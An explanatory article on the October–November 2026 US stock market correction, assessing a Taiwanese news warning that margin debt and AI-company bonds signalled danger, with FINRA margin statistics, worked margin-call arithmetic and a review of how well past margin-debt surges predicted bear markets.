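# Margin debt and AI bonds as warning signs in the November 2026 stock market correction

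## The warning of November 2026 and the market it described

The US stock market fell sharply in October and November 2026, four years into a rise due in large part to enthusiasm for artificial intelligence (AI). The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, set a record on 6 October and closed 11.6% below it on 20 November. A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. The bull market, or long rise between two bear markets, had begun in October 2022.

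As share prices rose, investors borrowed more from their brokers to buy shares, and companies that build or rent out computing power for AI sold more bonds to pay for data centres. When prices fell, commentators pointed to both kinds of borrowing as signs that worse was coming.

### The NOWnews report

On 30 November, the Taiwanese news site NOWnews published 徐 (2026), *美股2大泡沫恐同步破裂！外媒揭警訊 融資、AI債券市場都亮紅燈*, whose headline begins, roughly, "Two big US stock bubbles may burst together". The article carried a warning that margin lending and the market for AI bonds were both showing signs of danger. 徐 described a bull market that had run since October 2022 on the AI boom and the building of data centres, and that had at one point doubled the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq from their lows.

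The headline and summary attribute this warning only to "foreign media", which could mean a wire story quoting a central bank or a columnist interpreting a chart, so readers have to judge the warning on the evidence alone.

Both parts of the warning had appeared earlier. On 14 September, 证券时报's *今夜闪崩暴跌，三重利空围攻“华尔街最大泡沫”，AI盛宴重大转变* (2026), a report in a Chinese financial daily, described margin debt as Wall Street's biggest bubble. In the week of the October record, 许's *五大信号警示市场隐患！AI泡沫与美债危机或同步逼近* relayed a Financial Times article reporting that the cost of insuring AI companies' debt was rising while share prices were at their highs.

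The warning runs together four claims, and they need different evidence.

- **Margin debt is dangerous.** This depends on how large the loans are beside the accounts that back them, and on what happened after earlier surges in borrowing.
- **AI bonds are in trouble.** Bond prices can confirm or refute this directly, one company at a time. It may well be true of some borrowers and false of others.
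- **Both could break at once.** Two bad readings in the same month are not enough here. Either a fall in one market has to cause a fall in the other, or something else, such as higher interest rates, has to hit both.
- **The bull market could end.** This is a forecast about share prices, and disappointing profits could make it come true even if every margin loan and every bond were sound.

The word "could" also makes the last two claims very hard to refute, because any bull market could end. The useful version is that the two signals make an end meaningfully more likely.

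### The terms

Margin debt is money that investors have borrowed from their brokers against the securities in their accounts. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, publishes the total every month, and according to 证券时报 it reached a record $1.502 trillion in June 2026. The loan stays the same size when share prices fall, so the whole loss comes out of the investor's part of the account. If that part gets too small, the broker makes a margin call, which requires the borrower to add cash or sell securities. If many borrowers sell at once, their sales push prices down further.

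A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company that sells it promises to pay interest, usually at a fixed rate, and to repay the loan on a set date. The bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it to that date, so the yield rises when the price falls. A general rise in interest rates also raises yields, whoever the borrower is, so lenders watch the spread, which is the extra yield a company's bond pays over a US government bond of similar maturity. Traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

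A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Its annual price is quoted in basis points of the sum insured, so at 300 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $300,000 a year. Banks and other lenders use these contracts to hedge their loans, as 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) explained in late October, when the price of insuring several AI borrowers' debt had jumped. A high price does not mean that a default has happened, or even that one is likely.

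Headlines about "AI bonds" cover debt from two groups of companies that pose quite different risks to lenders. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and have big profits from older businesses. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI computing power and depend heavily on debt. Bonds from CoreWeave, the most frequently mentioned neocloud, yielded close to 15% by mid-November, according to 金融界's *AI泡沫破裂的首张多米诺骨牌？* (2026).

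### From the 2022 low to the October record

The S&P 500 reached the bottom of the previous bear market on 12 October 2022, when it closed at 3,577. Its rise from there had one serious interruption, a fall of almost 19% between February and April 2025, when new US tariffs alarmed investors. That fall was deeper than any in the autumn of 2026, but it did not end the bull market under the usual definition, which requires a fall of at least 20%.

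The S&P 500 reached its record close, about 7,820, on 6 October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026) gives the level in its title, and the 8.2% fall reported six weeks later in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) implies a peak a few points lower. The index was then at more than twice its 2022 low, as 徐 wrote.

The Nasdaq composite, a technology-heavy index of shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, also closed at a record that day. But the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 large companies, was still about 5% below its August peak, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

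### October: a narrow fall

The first losses were small. On 14 October the S&P 500 fell 1.1%, its worst day since July, after a report showed inflation accelerating. It was the index's fifth loss in the six sessions since its record, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026).

Eight days later, on 22 October, the index fell 1.2%, and this time the losses were almost all in AI shares. 李 reported in *AI交易何时止跌？* that 335 S&P 500 companies rose that day. A version of the index that gives every company the same weight gained 0.7%. The ordinary S&P 500 weights companies by market value, so falls in a few very large companies can lower it while most shares rise.

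Chip shares had weakened by then too. On 26 October the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the usual gauge of chipmakers' shares, was close to its average over the previous 200 trading days and near the range traders call oversold, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网's *美股回高点受阻* (2026). Its companies traded at about 17 times their expected profits.

陶 (2026), an investment firm's chief economist, argued on the same day in the column *美股巨震，是熊市来临还是重新洗牌？* that bond investors had been selling AI debt for two months before shareholders followed. 陶's explanation is that bondholders collect only the agreed interest, however well the company does, so they have little reason to sit through rising risk, while shareholders may still hope for growth. That would explain why trouble in AI bonds came before trouble in AI shares. It does not show that the trouble in bonds caused the trouble in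 shares, since both groups were looking at the same companies and the same bills for data centres.

Lenders grew more nervous in late October. 金融界 reported that in the days before 29 October, the cost of default swaps on the chip company Broadcom, the rocket company SpaceX and the software company Oracle rose sharply to levels more common for junk-rated borrowers, which rating agencies consider more likely to default.

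### November: the slide and the rebound

In mid-November investors were still moving money around within the stock market. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) reported that technology shares lost 1.7% on 13 November, while consumer staples gained 1.39%. Consumer staples companies make food, drink and household goods, and their sales hold up fairly well in bad times. The Dow rose slightly that day.

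The following week was much worse, with the S&P 500 losing 8.6%. On Thursday 19 November the index fell 2% and more than 90% of its companies declined, according to ABC News, even though investors warmly welcomed the newly listed shares of the AI company Anthropic that day. On Friday the index lost another 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite 5.28%. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, dropped 14%. This was the S&P 500's seventh loss in a row, its longest losing streak since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), which drew on agency reports.

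Staples rose 0.7% even on that Friday, while health care was almost unchanged and technology fell 7.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are sharply lower* (2026). So the losses on the worst day of the correction were mainly in technology shares. On Thursday, however, almost everything fell. The claim that investors "rotated into staples" in November therefore fits Friday better than Thursday.

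AI shares then rallied after Nvidia's board unexpectedly reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on Monday 23 November. On Wednesday the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% during the day but closed only 0.3% lower, as ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) reported. A jump on Friday 27 November completed the market's strongest week in more than a year, according to Troise's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still on course for their worst November since 2008, Reuters reported in *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

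NOWnews published its article early on Monday 30 November, Taipei time, before trading opened in New York. Readers therefore saw the warning after the steepest part of the fall and just after a strong rebound. US shares rose again that day.

The recovery stalled within the week. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.47% and the Nasdaq composite 2.37%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) linked the fall to news about OpenAI and Nvidia. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, and Nvidia was reportedly about to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. Nvidia lost 7.81%. Two other chip companies, AMD and Broadcom, fell by about as much, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Most shares outside technology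 held up better, much as they had in October.

### Correction or bear market

The table gives closing levels and shows the Nasdaq composite's fall from its 12 November close of 25,366. The index's record was at least that high, so its fall from the record was at least as large.

| Close, 2026 | S&P 500 | Below record of about 7,820 | Nasdaq composite | Below close of 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
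| 13 November | 7,561.67 | 3.3% | 25,136.27 | 0.9% |
| 19 November | 7,175.83 | 8.2% | 23,879.20 | 5.9% |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | 22,617.73 | 10.8% |
| 25 November | 7,182.78 | 8.1% | 23,585.80 | 7.0% |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | 6.7% | 24,129.50 | 4.9% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 24,186.78 | 4.6% |

The S&P 500 and the Dow both met the definition of a correction on 20 November. By 27 November the S&P 500 was back within 10% of its record, and a week later it had barely moved. The Nasdaq composite's losses from 12 to 20 November were enough on their own to put it in correction.

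Of these indexes, the Nasdaq-100, which holds the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, came closest to a bear market. Inquisitr reported that it was briefly more than 20% below its recent high on 20 November. Losses at Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom suggest that chipmakers fell further than the market as a whole, but single-day falls at individual companies are not enough to determine whether the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed in a bear market.

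At its November low, the S&P 500 was still 93% above its low of October 2022. By the usual definition, the bull market would end if the index closed at about 6,256 or below, a further fall of about 14% from its level on 4 December.

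## How to read the margin debt figure

Half of the NOWnews warning rests on FINRA's monthly total of margin debt, which was about $1.45 trillion for October 2026. There is little reason to doubt the figure, but it is weeks old when it is published, and it looks alarming or fairly modest depending on what it is compared with.

### What FINRA counts

Brokers record each margin loan as a debit balance in the customer's margin account. Paragraph (d) of FINRA's *4521. Notifications, Questionnaires and Reports* requires each member firm with margin accounts to report its customers' total debit balances as of the last business day of the month. Firms also report "free credit balances", roughly the cash in customers' brokerage accounts. Reports are due by the sixth business day of the next month, and FINRA generally publishes the combined totals in the third week of that month.

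Firms report on a "settlement date basis", which means a trade counts only once cash and shares have changed hands. US stock trades normally settle one business day later, so a purchase on the last day of October adds nothing to October's debt.

FINRA publishes the totals in *Margin Statistics* and cautions that some monthly variation may come from firms changing how they calculate their balances. The series also has a break in February 2010. Before then, FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange each collected figures from their own member firms, so comparisons with 2000 or 2007 combine two sets of data.

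### What the total leaves out

Margin debt includes borrowing by both large and small customers. The rule excludes the accounts of other FINRA members and of some of a firm's own staff, but it covers a hedge fund that borrows in an ordinary margin account as well as an individual investor. FINRA publishes no breakdown by type of customer, so readers cannot tell from the total how much each type borrowed. Many commentators still treat the figure as a measure of small investors' borrowing. For example, Convex's *FINRA Margin Debt*, a data vendor's guide, calls it a "retail leverage proxy".

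Many people also borrow to buy shares outside margin accounts. Channelchek's *Will Investors Keep Reducing Leverage?* mentions home-equity loans and credit cards. Banks also lend against share portfolios. Leveraged funds magnify gains and losses inside the fund, so an investor can own one without owing a broker money.

A month-end count also misses loans that last only a few hours. Under the day-trading rules in force in April 2026, frequent day traders could buy shares worth four times their spare equity (Federal Register, 2026). If they sold those shares before the close, they left no debit balance.

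A more serious gap is that FINRA publishes the amount borrowed but not the value of the securities behind the loans. A debt of $1.4 trillion would be precarious against accounts worth $3 trillion but fairly safe against accounts worth $10 trillion. Readers therefore can't tell from FINRA's table how close the typical borrower is to a margin call.

The Federal Reserve also measures what customers owe their brokers, and its total is about half of FINRA's. *Security Brokers and Dealers; Receivables Due from Customers*, a series in the Federal Reserve's online database, FRED, was $609.7 billion at the end of 2025, when FINRA's total was $1,225.6 billion. During 2025 the Federal Reserve's measure grew by 26% and FINRA's by 36%. Borrowing rose quickly by both measures, but comparisons between dates need to use a single series.

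### How a margin loan works

Two rules limit margin loans. The Federal Reserve Board's Regulation T requires a customer to put up at least 50% of the price of most shares when buying them. After the purchase, FINRA's Rule 4210 requires the customer's equity to stay at or above 25% of the shares' current value, as CertFuel's *Margin Requirements*, a study guide for brokers' exams, explains.

Equity is the part of the account that belongs to the customer. Under FINRA's *Interpretations of Rule 4210* (2024), it equals the value of the shares minus the loan if the account has no cash and no bets on falling prices.

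The 25% requirement is a minimum. Most brokers set stricter "house" requirements, according to Varsity Tutors, a tutoring company. For leveraged funds, FINRA requires 50% if the fund aims for twice the daily move of its benchmark and 75% if it aims for three times, according to CertFuel. Accounts that hold a lot of one stock may also face higher requirements.

Suppose an investor buys $20,000 of stock with $10,000 in cash and a $10,000 loan. If V is the value of the stock and L is the loan, the investor's equity as a share of the account is (V − L) ÷ V. If the maintenance requirement is m, the broker makes a margin call once V drops below L ÷ (1 − m).

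| Maintenance requirement | Call comes when the stock is worth less than | Fall from $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (FINRA's minimum) | $13,333 | 33% |
| 30% | $14,286 | 29% |
| 40% | $16,667 | 17% |
| 50% (a fund aiming at twice the daily move) | $20,000 | any fall |

An investor who knows only FINRA's minimum might expect to get through a fall of almost a third without a margin call, but receive one after half that fall because the broker's house rule is stricter.

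If the stock now falls to $12,000, the investor still owes $10,000 and has $2,000 of equity, or 16.7% of the account. A 25% requirement means the investor needs $3,000. Achievable, another exam-preparation company, says an investor can fix this by paying in cash, adding stock that carries no loan, or selling stock. In this example, the investor could pay in $1,000 of cash or add $1,333 of stock.

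An investor who sells stock instead has to sell $4,000 worth, which is four times the shortfall and a third of the remaining holding. The sale pays down the loan but leaves the equity at $2,000, so the account has to shrink to $8,000 for that equity to be 25% of it. The sale also leaves no cushion. If the stock drops another 10%, the remaining $8,000 becomes $7,200, the equity falls to $1,200, and the investor has to sell another $2,400.

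Borrowers who get a margin call after prices drop and have no spare cash have to sell several dollars of stock for every dollar of the call. According to CertFuel, FINRA allows at most 15 business days to meet a call, but brokers' contracts usually let them sell the customer's shares much sooner.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how the correction could have affected a borrower. An investor who borrowed the full 50% to buy $20,000 of a fund tracking the S&P 500 at the record on 6 October would have held $17,680 at the low on 20 November, after a fall of 11.6%. The equity share would have been 43%, so even a broker with a 40% house rule would not have made a margin call.

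Someone who bought Nvidia on the same terms the day before its 14% fall would have ended that day with 42% equity, just above the level that triggers a margin call. Margin calls in November were therefore more likely among people who had borrowed against a few technology shares or leveraged funds than among those who held a broad range of shares.

Investors can also borrow more when prices rise, because Regulation T's limit is based on current values when they buy again. If the $20,000 of stock rises to $30,000, the investor's equity doubles to $20,000. That can support a $40,000 holding, so the investor can borrow another $10,000 to buy more stock. The loan has then doubled, but equity is again 50% of the holding.

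An investor who keeps the same loan as stock prices rise becomes much safer. With $30,000 of stock and a $10,000 loan, the price would have to fall 56% to trigger a margin call at a 25% maintenance requirement. Total margin debt should therefore be expected to rise in a rising market, and the increase does not by itself mean that borrowers have become more fragile.

### From $851 billion to $1.5 trillion

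Margin debt was $850.6 billion in April 2025, after the tariff sell-off. It then rose 77% in fourteen months, to its record in June 2026. The table combines the current edition of FINRA's *Margin Statistics* with an earlier edition that covers spring 2025. Customers' cash is the sum of free credit balances in cash and margin accounts.

| End of month | Margin debt ($ billion) | Customers' cash ($ billion) | Debt per dollar of cash |
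|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 850.6 | 363.8 | 2.3 |
| May | 921.0 | 364.4 | 2.5 |
| June | 1,008.0 | 386.2 | 2.6 |
| July | 1,022.5 | 381.4 | 2.7 |
| August | 1,059.7 | 369.8 | 2.9 |
| September | 1,126.5 | 399.0 | 2.8 |
| October | 1,183.7 | 393.3 | 3.0 |
| November | 1,214.3 | 396.5 | 3.1 |
| December | 1,225.6 | 411.5 | 3.0 |
| January 2026 | 1,279.0 | 400.6 | 3.2 |
| February | 1,253.2 | 405.1 | 3.1 |
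| March | 1,220.9 | 427.5 | 2.9 |
| April | 1,304.3 | 433.3 | 3.0 |
| May | 1,415.6 | 423.9 | 3.3 |
| June | 1,502.1 | 440.9 | 3.4 |
| July | 1,417.2 | 422.4 | 3.4 |
| August | about 1,454 | – | – |
| September | about 1,480 | about 434 | 3.4 |
| October | about 1,448 | about 423 | 3.4 |

The figures up to July 2026 come directly from FINRA. Advisor Perspectives, a US publication for financial advisers that charts FINRA's data each month, reported a September total of $1.48 trillion, up 1.8% from August. The August entry in the table is calculated from those two numbers.

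*Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (Mark, 2026) put margin debt at $1.448 trillion in October 2026. It is a post on a market blog, which is not the best authority, but Advisor Perspectives reported a similar $1.45 trillion and a fall of 2.3% from September. Applying that fall to September's figure gives about $1.446 trillion, which is close to the blog's figure. Advisor Perspectives gave no annual change for October, citing the US government shutdown of 2025. FINRA's table does include October 2025, and margin debt rose 22% over the year.

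Most of the final climb came in the spring of 2026, when margin debt rose 23% in three months. It then fell by $85 billion in July, the largest monthly fall in the table. Some borrowers may have chosen to sell shares, others may have sold because their brokers forced them to, and others may have repaid their loans with cash. All three reduce the total in the same way. By September the debt was rising again and was within 1.5% of the record.

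### How the alarm changes with the measure

A record in dollars means little on its own, because share prices and incomes tend to rise over the years and margin debt keeps setting records along with them. *Margin Call*, a commentary on the June figure by the research firm Continuum Economics, made this point. Analysts usually adjust for this by dividing margin debt by another measure, and their choice of measure affects how high the debt looks.

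| Measure | Mid or late 2026 | An earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $1.448 trillion in October | $1.502 trillion in June 2026 |
| Growth over a year | 22% in October | 53.7% in May 2026 |
| Share of GDP | 4.6% in June | 3.97% in October 2021 |
| Share of stock market value | about 1.5% in June | 1.13% at end of 2025, using a different market total |
| Debt per dollar of customers' cash | 3.4 in October | 2.3 in April 2025 |

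**Growth.** Margin debt grew 53.7% in the year to May, and Nathan Peterson, a researcher at the broker Schwab, saw some "speculative excess" in the rise. By September the annual rate had fallen to 31.4%, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026) warned readers not to confuse the growth rate with the balance. Margin debt was higher in October than in May even though its annual growth had more than halved. The later figures were being compared with a higher base, because the total had been climbing steeply a year earlier. Slower annual growth therefore doesn't prove that investors are paying back their loans. Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference, lowering September's rate from 31.4% to 26.7%, according to Advisor Perspectives.

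Margin debt can be compared with GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Continuum Economics put the June total at about 4.6% of GDP, and October's debt would be about 4.4% of the same GDP. Convex gives 3.97% for October 2021, the peak of the previous surge in borrowing, so by this measure investors had borrowed more heavily in 2026. GDP is useful for comparison because it does not swing with share prices. But a rise in the ratio may mean only that shares have become more valuable compared with the economy, and the ratio leaves out the shares and cash that investors use to repay margin loans.

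Continuum Economics also compared the June debt with the value of the broad US stock market and got about 1.5%, a much less frightening figure. To repay every loan, borrowers would have to sell about $1.50 of every $100 of shares in the market at June prices. *Greed Is Good Actually*, a market blog post from TrendLabs, argues for using this comparison instead of the dollar total, with a chart by Stephen Suttmeier, a former Bank of America analyst.

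As Continuum Economics points out, share prices and borrowing rise together, so the ratio of margin debt to market value can look safe even at the top of a boom. If share prices then fell 20% and borrowing stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 1.5% to almost 1.9%. The ratio also hides concentration in what borrowers own. If they mostly own the same few technology companies, their debt is much larger relative to the value of those companies than to the value of the whole market.

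The 1.5% from Continuum Economics and the 1.13% that Wealth in America, a statistics site, gives for the end of 2025 do not form a trend, because the two sources divided margin debt by different totals for the stock market's value. Wealth in America used a Federal Reserve total that comes to about $108 trillion, while the Continuum Economics figure implies a market of roughly $100 trillion. Treating the two ratios as one series would mean that the ratio rose by a third in six months. Margin debt rose by only 23% in that time, so the stock market would have had to lose value.

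Margin debt fell by $54 billion between June and October, but cash in brokerage accounts fell too. Customers still owed about $3.40 for every dollar of cash they held, no less than in June. Advisor Perspectives reports that debt exceeded cash by $1,025 billion in October. The gap was $487 billion in April 2025.

The comparison of margin debt with free credit balances is the most worrying one, but it is a poor guide to whether borrowers can meet a margin call. Much of the cash in those balances belongs to people without margin loans, so borrowers can't use it. Borrowers may also have savings in money-market funds or bank accounts, which free credit balances don't include.

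The result also depends heavily on the definition of cash. A broader Federal Reserve series, FRED's *Security Brokers and Dealers; Payables to Customers*, covers everything that brokers owe their customers, including margin deposits, and was $1,091 billion at the end of 2025. By the Federal Reserve's measures, brokers owed customers a net $481 billion, while FINRA's figures for the same date show customers owing brokers a net $814 billion. The broader series probably makes customers look safer than they are, because they cannot freely spend all of the money in it. Still, the gap is a weak basis for a forecast because its sign depends on the definition used.

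Mark's post also repeated a comparison from the social network X, in which margin debt equaled 62% of all US currency in circulation. Readers can safely ignore this ratio because borrowers don't repay margin loans in banknotes.

Continuum Economics tried to avoid the choice by combining three things in one index: the size of margin debt relative to the economy, its distance above its recent trend, and how long it had stayed there. The June 2026 reading was in the top tenth of all readings. A reading of 90 on the index's 0-to-100 scale means that borrowing is unusually heavy by past standards, not that a crash is 90% likely. The measures against GDP and cash also show unusually heavy borrowing. The index does not measure how often heavy borrowing has come before a large fall, which has to be judged from what happened after earlier surges.

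### The October figure and the November falls

When NOWnews published its warning on 30 November, FINRA's latest margin debt figure was for October. Sales made on Friday 30 October, the last business day of that month, settled on Monday 2 November, so the last trades to affect the October balance were those of Thursday 29 October.

The figure was therefore a month old and predated almost all of the correction. On 13 November the S&P 500 was only 3.3% below its record. The October total was out by 19 November, when Mark wrote about it, and the index fell 3.7% the next day. Nobody could tell from FINRA's data whether, by the time the warning appeared, investors had repaid much of the $1.448 trillion or had borrowed more to buy shares at lower prices.

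On 14 August, in *The money investors borrow to trade in the U.S. stock market*, Wong and Mulvey (2026) said on the US broadcaster NPR that margin debt was "now above $1.5 trillion". That was the June balance, and the debt had already dropped to $1.417 trillion by the end of July. FINRA usually publishes the July figure in the third week of August, so it was probably not yet available.

The November balance will be the first to reflect the correction. FINRA will publish it in the third week of December if it keeps to its usual timetable. It will cover trades up to Friday 27 November, by which time the S&P 500 had recovered to within 7% of its record. If investors sold shares to repay loans on 20 November and borrowed again during the rebound, the month-end balance could be almost unchanged.

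## How well past surges in margin debt predicted falls

Sean Williams, a columnist for the US investment website the Motley Fool, argued several times in 2026 that the surge in margin debt was a rare warning sign. He said margin debt had risen by 65% or more in a short time only four times in about 30 years, and that share prices fell heavily after the first three. The fourth surge ended in June 2026.

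The claim spread beyond the Motley Fool. In September 证券时报 printed the full list, attributed it to unnamed analysts, and described such surges as one of the few indicators with a perfect predictive record. Duprey (2026) repeated the percentages in *Is the AI Bull Market About to Crash?* on 3 October, three days before the S&P 500's record high.

| Surge in margin debt | Rise | Length | Later fall in the S&P 500 | Debt peak to S&P 500 peak |
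|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 to March 2000 | 80% | 12 months | 49% | same month |
| June 2006 to July 2007 | 66% | 13 months | 57% | 3 months |
| March 2020 to October 2021 | 95% | 19 months | 25% | 2 months |
| April 2025 to June 2026 | 77% | 14 months | 11.6% by 20 November 2026 | 3 months, if the record of 6 October stands |

The figures are broadly right. The gaps in the last column follow the dates in Advisor Perspectives, which adds that the S&P 500's highest month-end close of 2000 came in August, five months after margin debt peaked. But the size of a surge did not predict the size of the fall. Of the three completed falls, the mildest followed the largest surge and the worst followed the smallest.

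### Three cases and a flexible rule

FINRA's margin debt series begins in January 1997. Since then the S&P 500 has had four bear markets, which began in 2000, 2007, 2020 and 2022. Even on Williams's own terms, no surge in borrowing preceded the 2020 bear market, when the index lost 34% in five weeks. The Federal Reserve's measure of what customers owe their brokers had grown by only 4% during 2019.

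That leaves three successes, and the rule that picks them out is loose. The threshold of 65% is just below the 66% surge of 2007, so a threshold of 70% would exclude the surge before the worst of the three falls. "A short time" means anything from 12 to 19 months. A slightly lower threshold would also have produced a false alarm, because by the Federal Reserve's measure margin lending grew by 64% in the 18 months after March 2009, when a bull market began that lasted almost eleven years.

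With a fixed 12-month window, the 2026 surge would not qualify, because annual growth in FINRA's margin debt total peaked at 53.7% in May.

Two of the four surges also started from a market low. In March 2020 and April 2025, share prices had just dropped sharply and margin debt had dropped with them, so part of the later rise only reversed the earlier drop. FINRA's total was $937.3 billion in January 2025, before the tariff sell-off. It rose 60% over the 17 months to June 2026, which is fast but below Williams's threshold.

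The most basic problem with margin debt as a warning sign is that it rises because share prices do. A signal based only on how far prices had climbed from a low would flag many of the same dates. Rising prices don't explain all of the growth in margin debt, though. Advisor Perspectives calculates that from 1997 to August 2026 margin debt grew by 570% after inflation and the S&P 500 by 361%.

### A test on seventy years of data

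Three cases are too few to support firm conclusions, but the Federal Reserve's quarterly series on FRED runs without gaps from the end of 1951. Since then, the S&P 500 and its predecessor have had 11 bear markets, counting the long declines of 2000–2002 and 2007–2009 as one each.

The table applies five versions of the rule to that series. An alarm is any quarter-end at which margin lending had grown by at least the stated amount, and alarms no more than a year apart count as one. An alarm is a success if the market peak before a bear market came in the same quarter or in the next eight.

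| Growth needed for an alarm | Alarms | Successes | False alarms | Bear markets with no alarm (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% in a year | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 60% in a year | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 50% in a year | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 40% in a year | 16 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 65% in 18 months | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A bear market began within the same window after six of the seven or eight alarms, compared with only about a third of all quarters. Very fast growth in margin debt has therefore probably meant a higher risk of a bear market.

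At the 40% threshold, most alarms were false, and the success rate was only a little better than the usual third. None of the five thresholds gave any warning of the bear markets that began in 1961, 1966, 2007 and 2020. Choosing the best threshold after seeing all five results also repeats the mistake of choosing 65% after seeing three crashes.

Williams counts 2007 as one of the three cases, but the signal is missing from the Federal Reserve's measure, which grew by 33% in the year to June 2007, about half the rise in the figures Williams uses. The two series cover different balances. Because the signal appears in one official count of margin loans but not the other, it is weak support for a "perfect" record.

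The alarm of 1983 was false under every version, since the S&P 500 lost only 14% over the following year or so. But Deuskar, Kumar and Poland (2017) point out in *Margin Credit and Stock Return Predictability* that the New York Stock Exchange's margin figures from before and after June 1983 can't be compared, because Regulation T changed. Part of that year's jump may therefore be due to the rule changes.

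Even the alarms that were followed by falls would have been hard to act on. After growth in margin debt passed 65% in March 1986, the S&P 500 rose another 41% before its peak in August 1987, and its low after that autumn's crash was only 6% below its level at the alarm. After the alarm of March 1955, even the low of the next bear market was above the level at the alarm, so investors who sold then never had a chance to buy back at a lower price.

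FINRA's figures for June 2026 would have set off two of the five alarms. Margin debt had risen 49% in a year, enough to trigger the 40% alarm but not the 50% one, and 67% in 18 months, enough to trigger the 18-month alarm. The 18-month alarm has one of the better records, so it deserves some weight. However, the 67% rise slightly overstates the case for alarm, because FINRA's total grew faster than the Federal Reserve's in 2025.

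Many warnings cite only a record level of margin debt, not its growth rate. Martens and Martens (2017), in *Margin Debt Sets Four New Peaks This Year*, raised a "red flag" in August 2017, after margin debt had reached $549 billion in April. The next bear market began two and a half years after the warning, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What researchers have found

Academic work on US margin accounts points almost the other way from the popular warning. Deuskar and colleagues looked for a signal in the money that investors could have borrowed but chose not to. They call it margin credit:

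margin credit = value of the shares × (1 − margin requirement) − margin debt

An investor with $30,000 of stock, a $10,000 loan and a 50% requirement has margin credit of $5,000. Leaving it unused suggests that the investor is cautious. Margin credit typically comes from gains, so the cautious investor has probably been right recently.

Deuskar and colleagues took the exchange's monthly figures for 1984 to 2014, divided them by GDP and removed the long-run upward trend. They based each forecast on data two months old, the newest investors would have had at the time. When margin credit was one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing) above normal, the S&P 500's return over the next month was 1.12 percentage points lower on average. The version published three years later, *Signal on the Margin* (Deuskar, Kumar and Poland, 2020), gives 1.11 points.

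A close fit to the past is easy to find, so the harder test was to forecast each month from 1994 onwards with only the data available by then. The score was

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the forecast ÷ average squared error of a simple historical average)

A positive score means the forecast was more accurate than always predicting the average of past returns. Forecasts of the next month's return based on margin credit scored 7.5%, which is very high for this kind of work. An investor who used the signal to move between shares and Treasury bills would have earned almost twice as much return per unit of risk as one who held the index.

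Plain margin debt failed the same test. Its monthly forecasts scored below zero, so an investor would have done better to ignore it. In hindsight, over the whole period, higher debt relative to GDP did go with lower returns, and it accounted for about 26% of the variation in returns over the following year, nearly as much as margin credit did. Williams's list also describes past crashes well, but nobody has shown that it could have forecast them.

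There are also reasons to be cautious about margin credit. Its ten highest readings all came in 2008, and it peaked in October, after much of the fall had already happened. Excluding January 2008 to June 2009 lowers the score from 7.5% to 2.1%. The name may also be misleading. The reporting rule that Deuskar and colleagues quote leaves out special memorandum accounts, where brokers record unused borrowing power, so the series may be closer to a count of idle cash in margin accounts.

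Credit balances in margin accounts did not give a strong warning in 2026. They were $223 billion in June, according to FINRA, or about 0.7% of GDP. They reached 2.6% in October 2008, in a series that covered fewer firms. But low balances don't rule out a fall. The measure cannot go below zero, so it picks up pessimism much better than excessive optimism, as Deuskar and colleagues stress.

Simpler tests of margin debt have had mixed results. CXO Advisory's *Aggregate Account Debt/Credit as Stock Market Indicators* sorted the months from 1997 to 2021 by the change in FINRA's margin debt total and found little connection with the next month's stock return. Quantpedia's *Can Margin Debt Help Predict SPY's Growth & Bear Markets?* got better results from trends in margin debt. It tested a rule that held an S&P 500 fund whenever margin debt was above its average of the past few months and short-term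 government bonds otherwise. From 1998 to 2024, this rule gave a better return for the risk than similar rules based on share prices, and combining the two did better still.

Under Quantpedia's rule, rising margin debt is a reason to own shares and falling debt is the danger sign. The rule would have kept an investor in the market for most of each of Williams's four surges, including the one that ended in June 2026. It would not have helped in November either. The latest total available at the end of October was September's $1.48 trillion, which was above its average over any period from six to twelve months, so the margin-debt half of the rule was still a signal to hold shares.

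Evidence on credit in general is stronger, but less specific to margin debt. *Credit Booms Forecast Sub-Par Performance of Equities*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes work by Josh Davis and Alan Taylor on 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2015. On average, shares did unusually badly after bank lending had grown quickly relative to GDP over three years. Margin loans are a very small part of lending in any economy, so the finding supports worry about debt-fuelled booms in general more than worry about FINRA's margin debt total.

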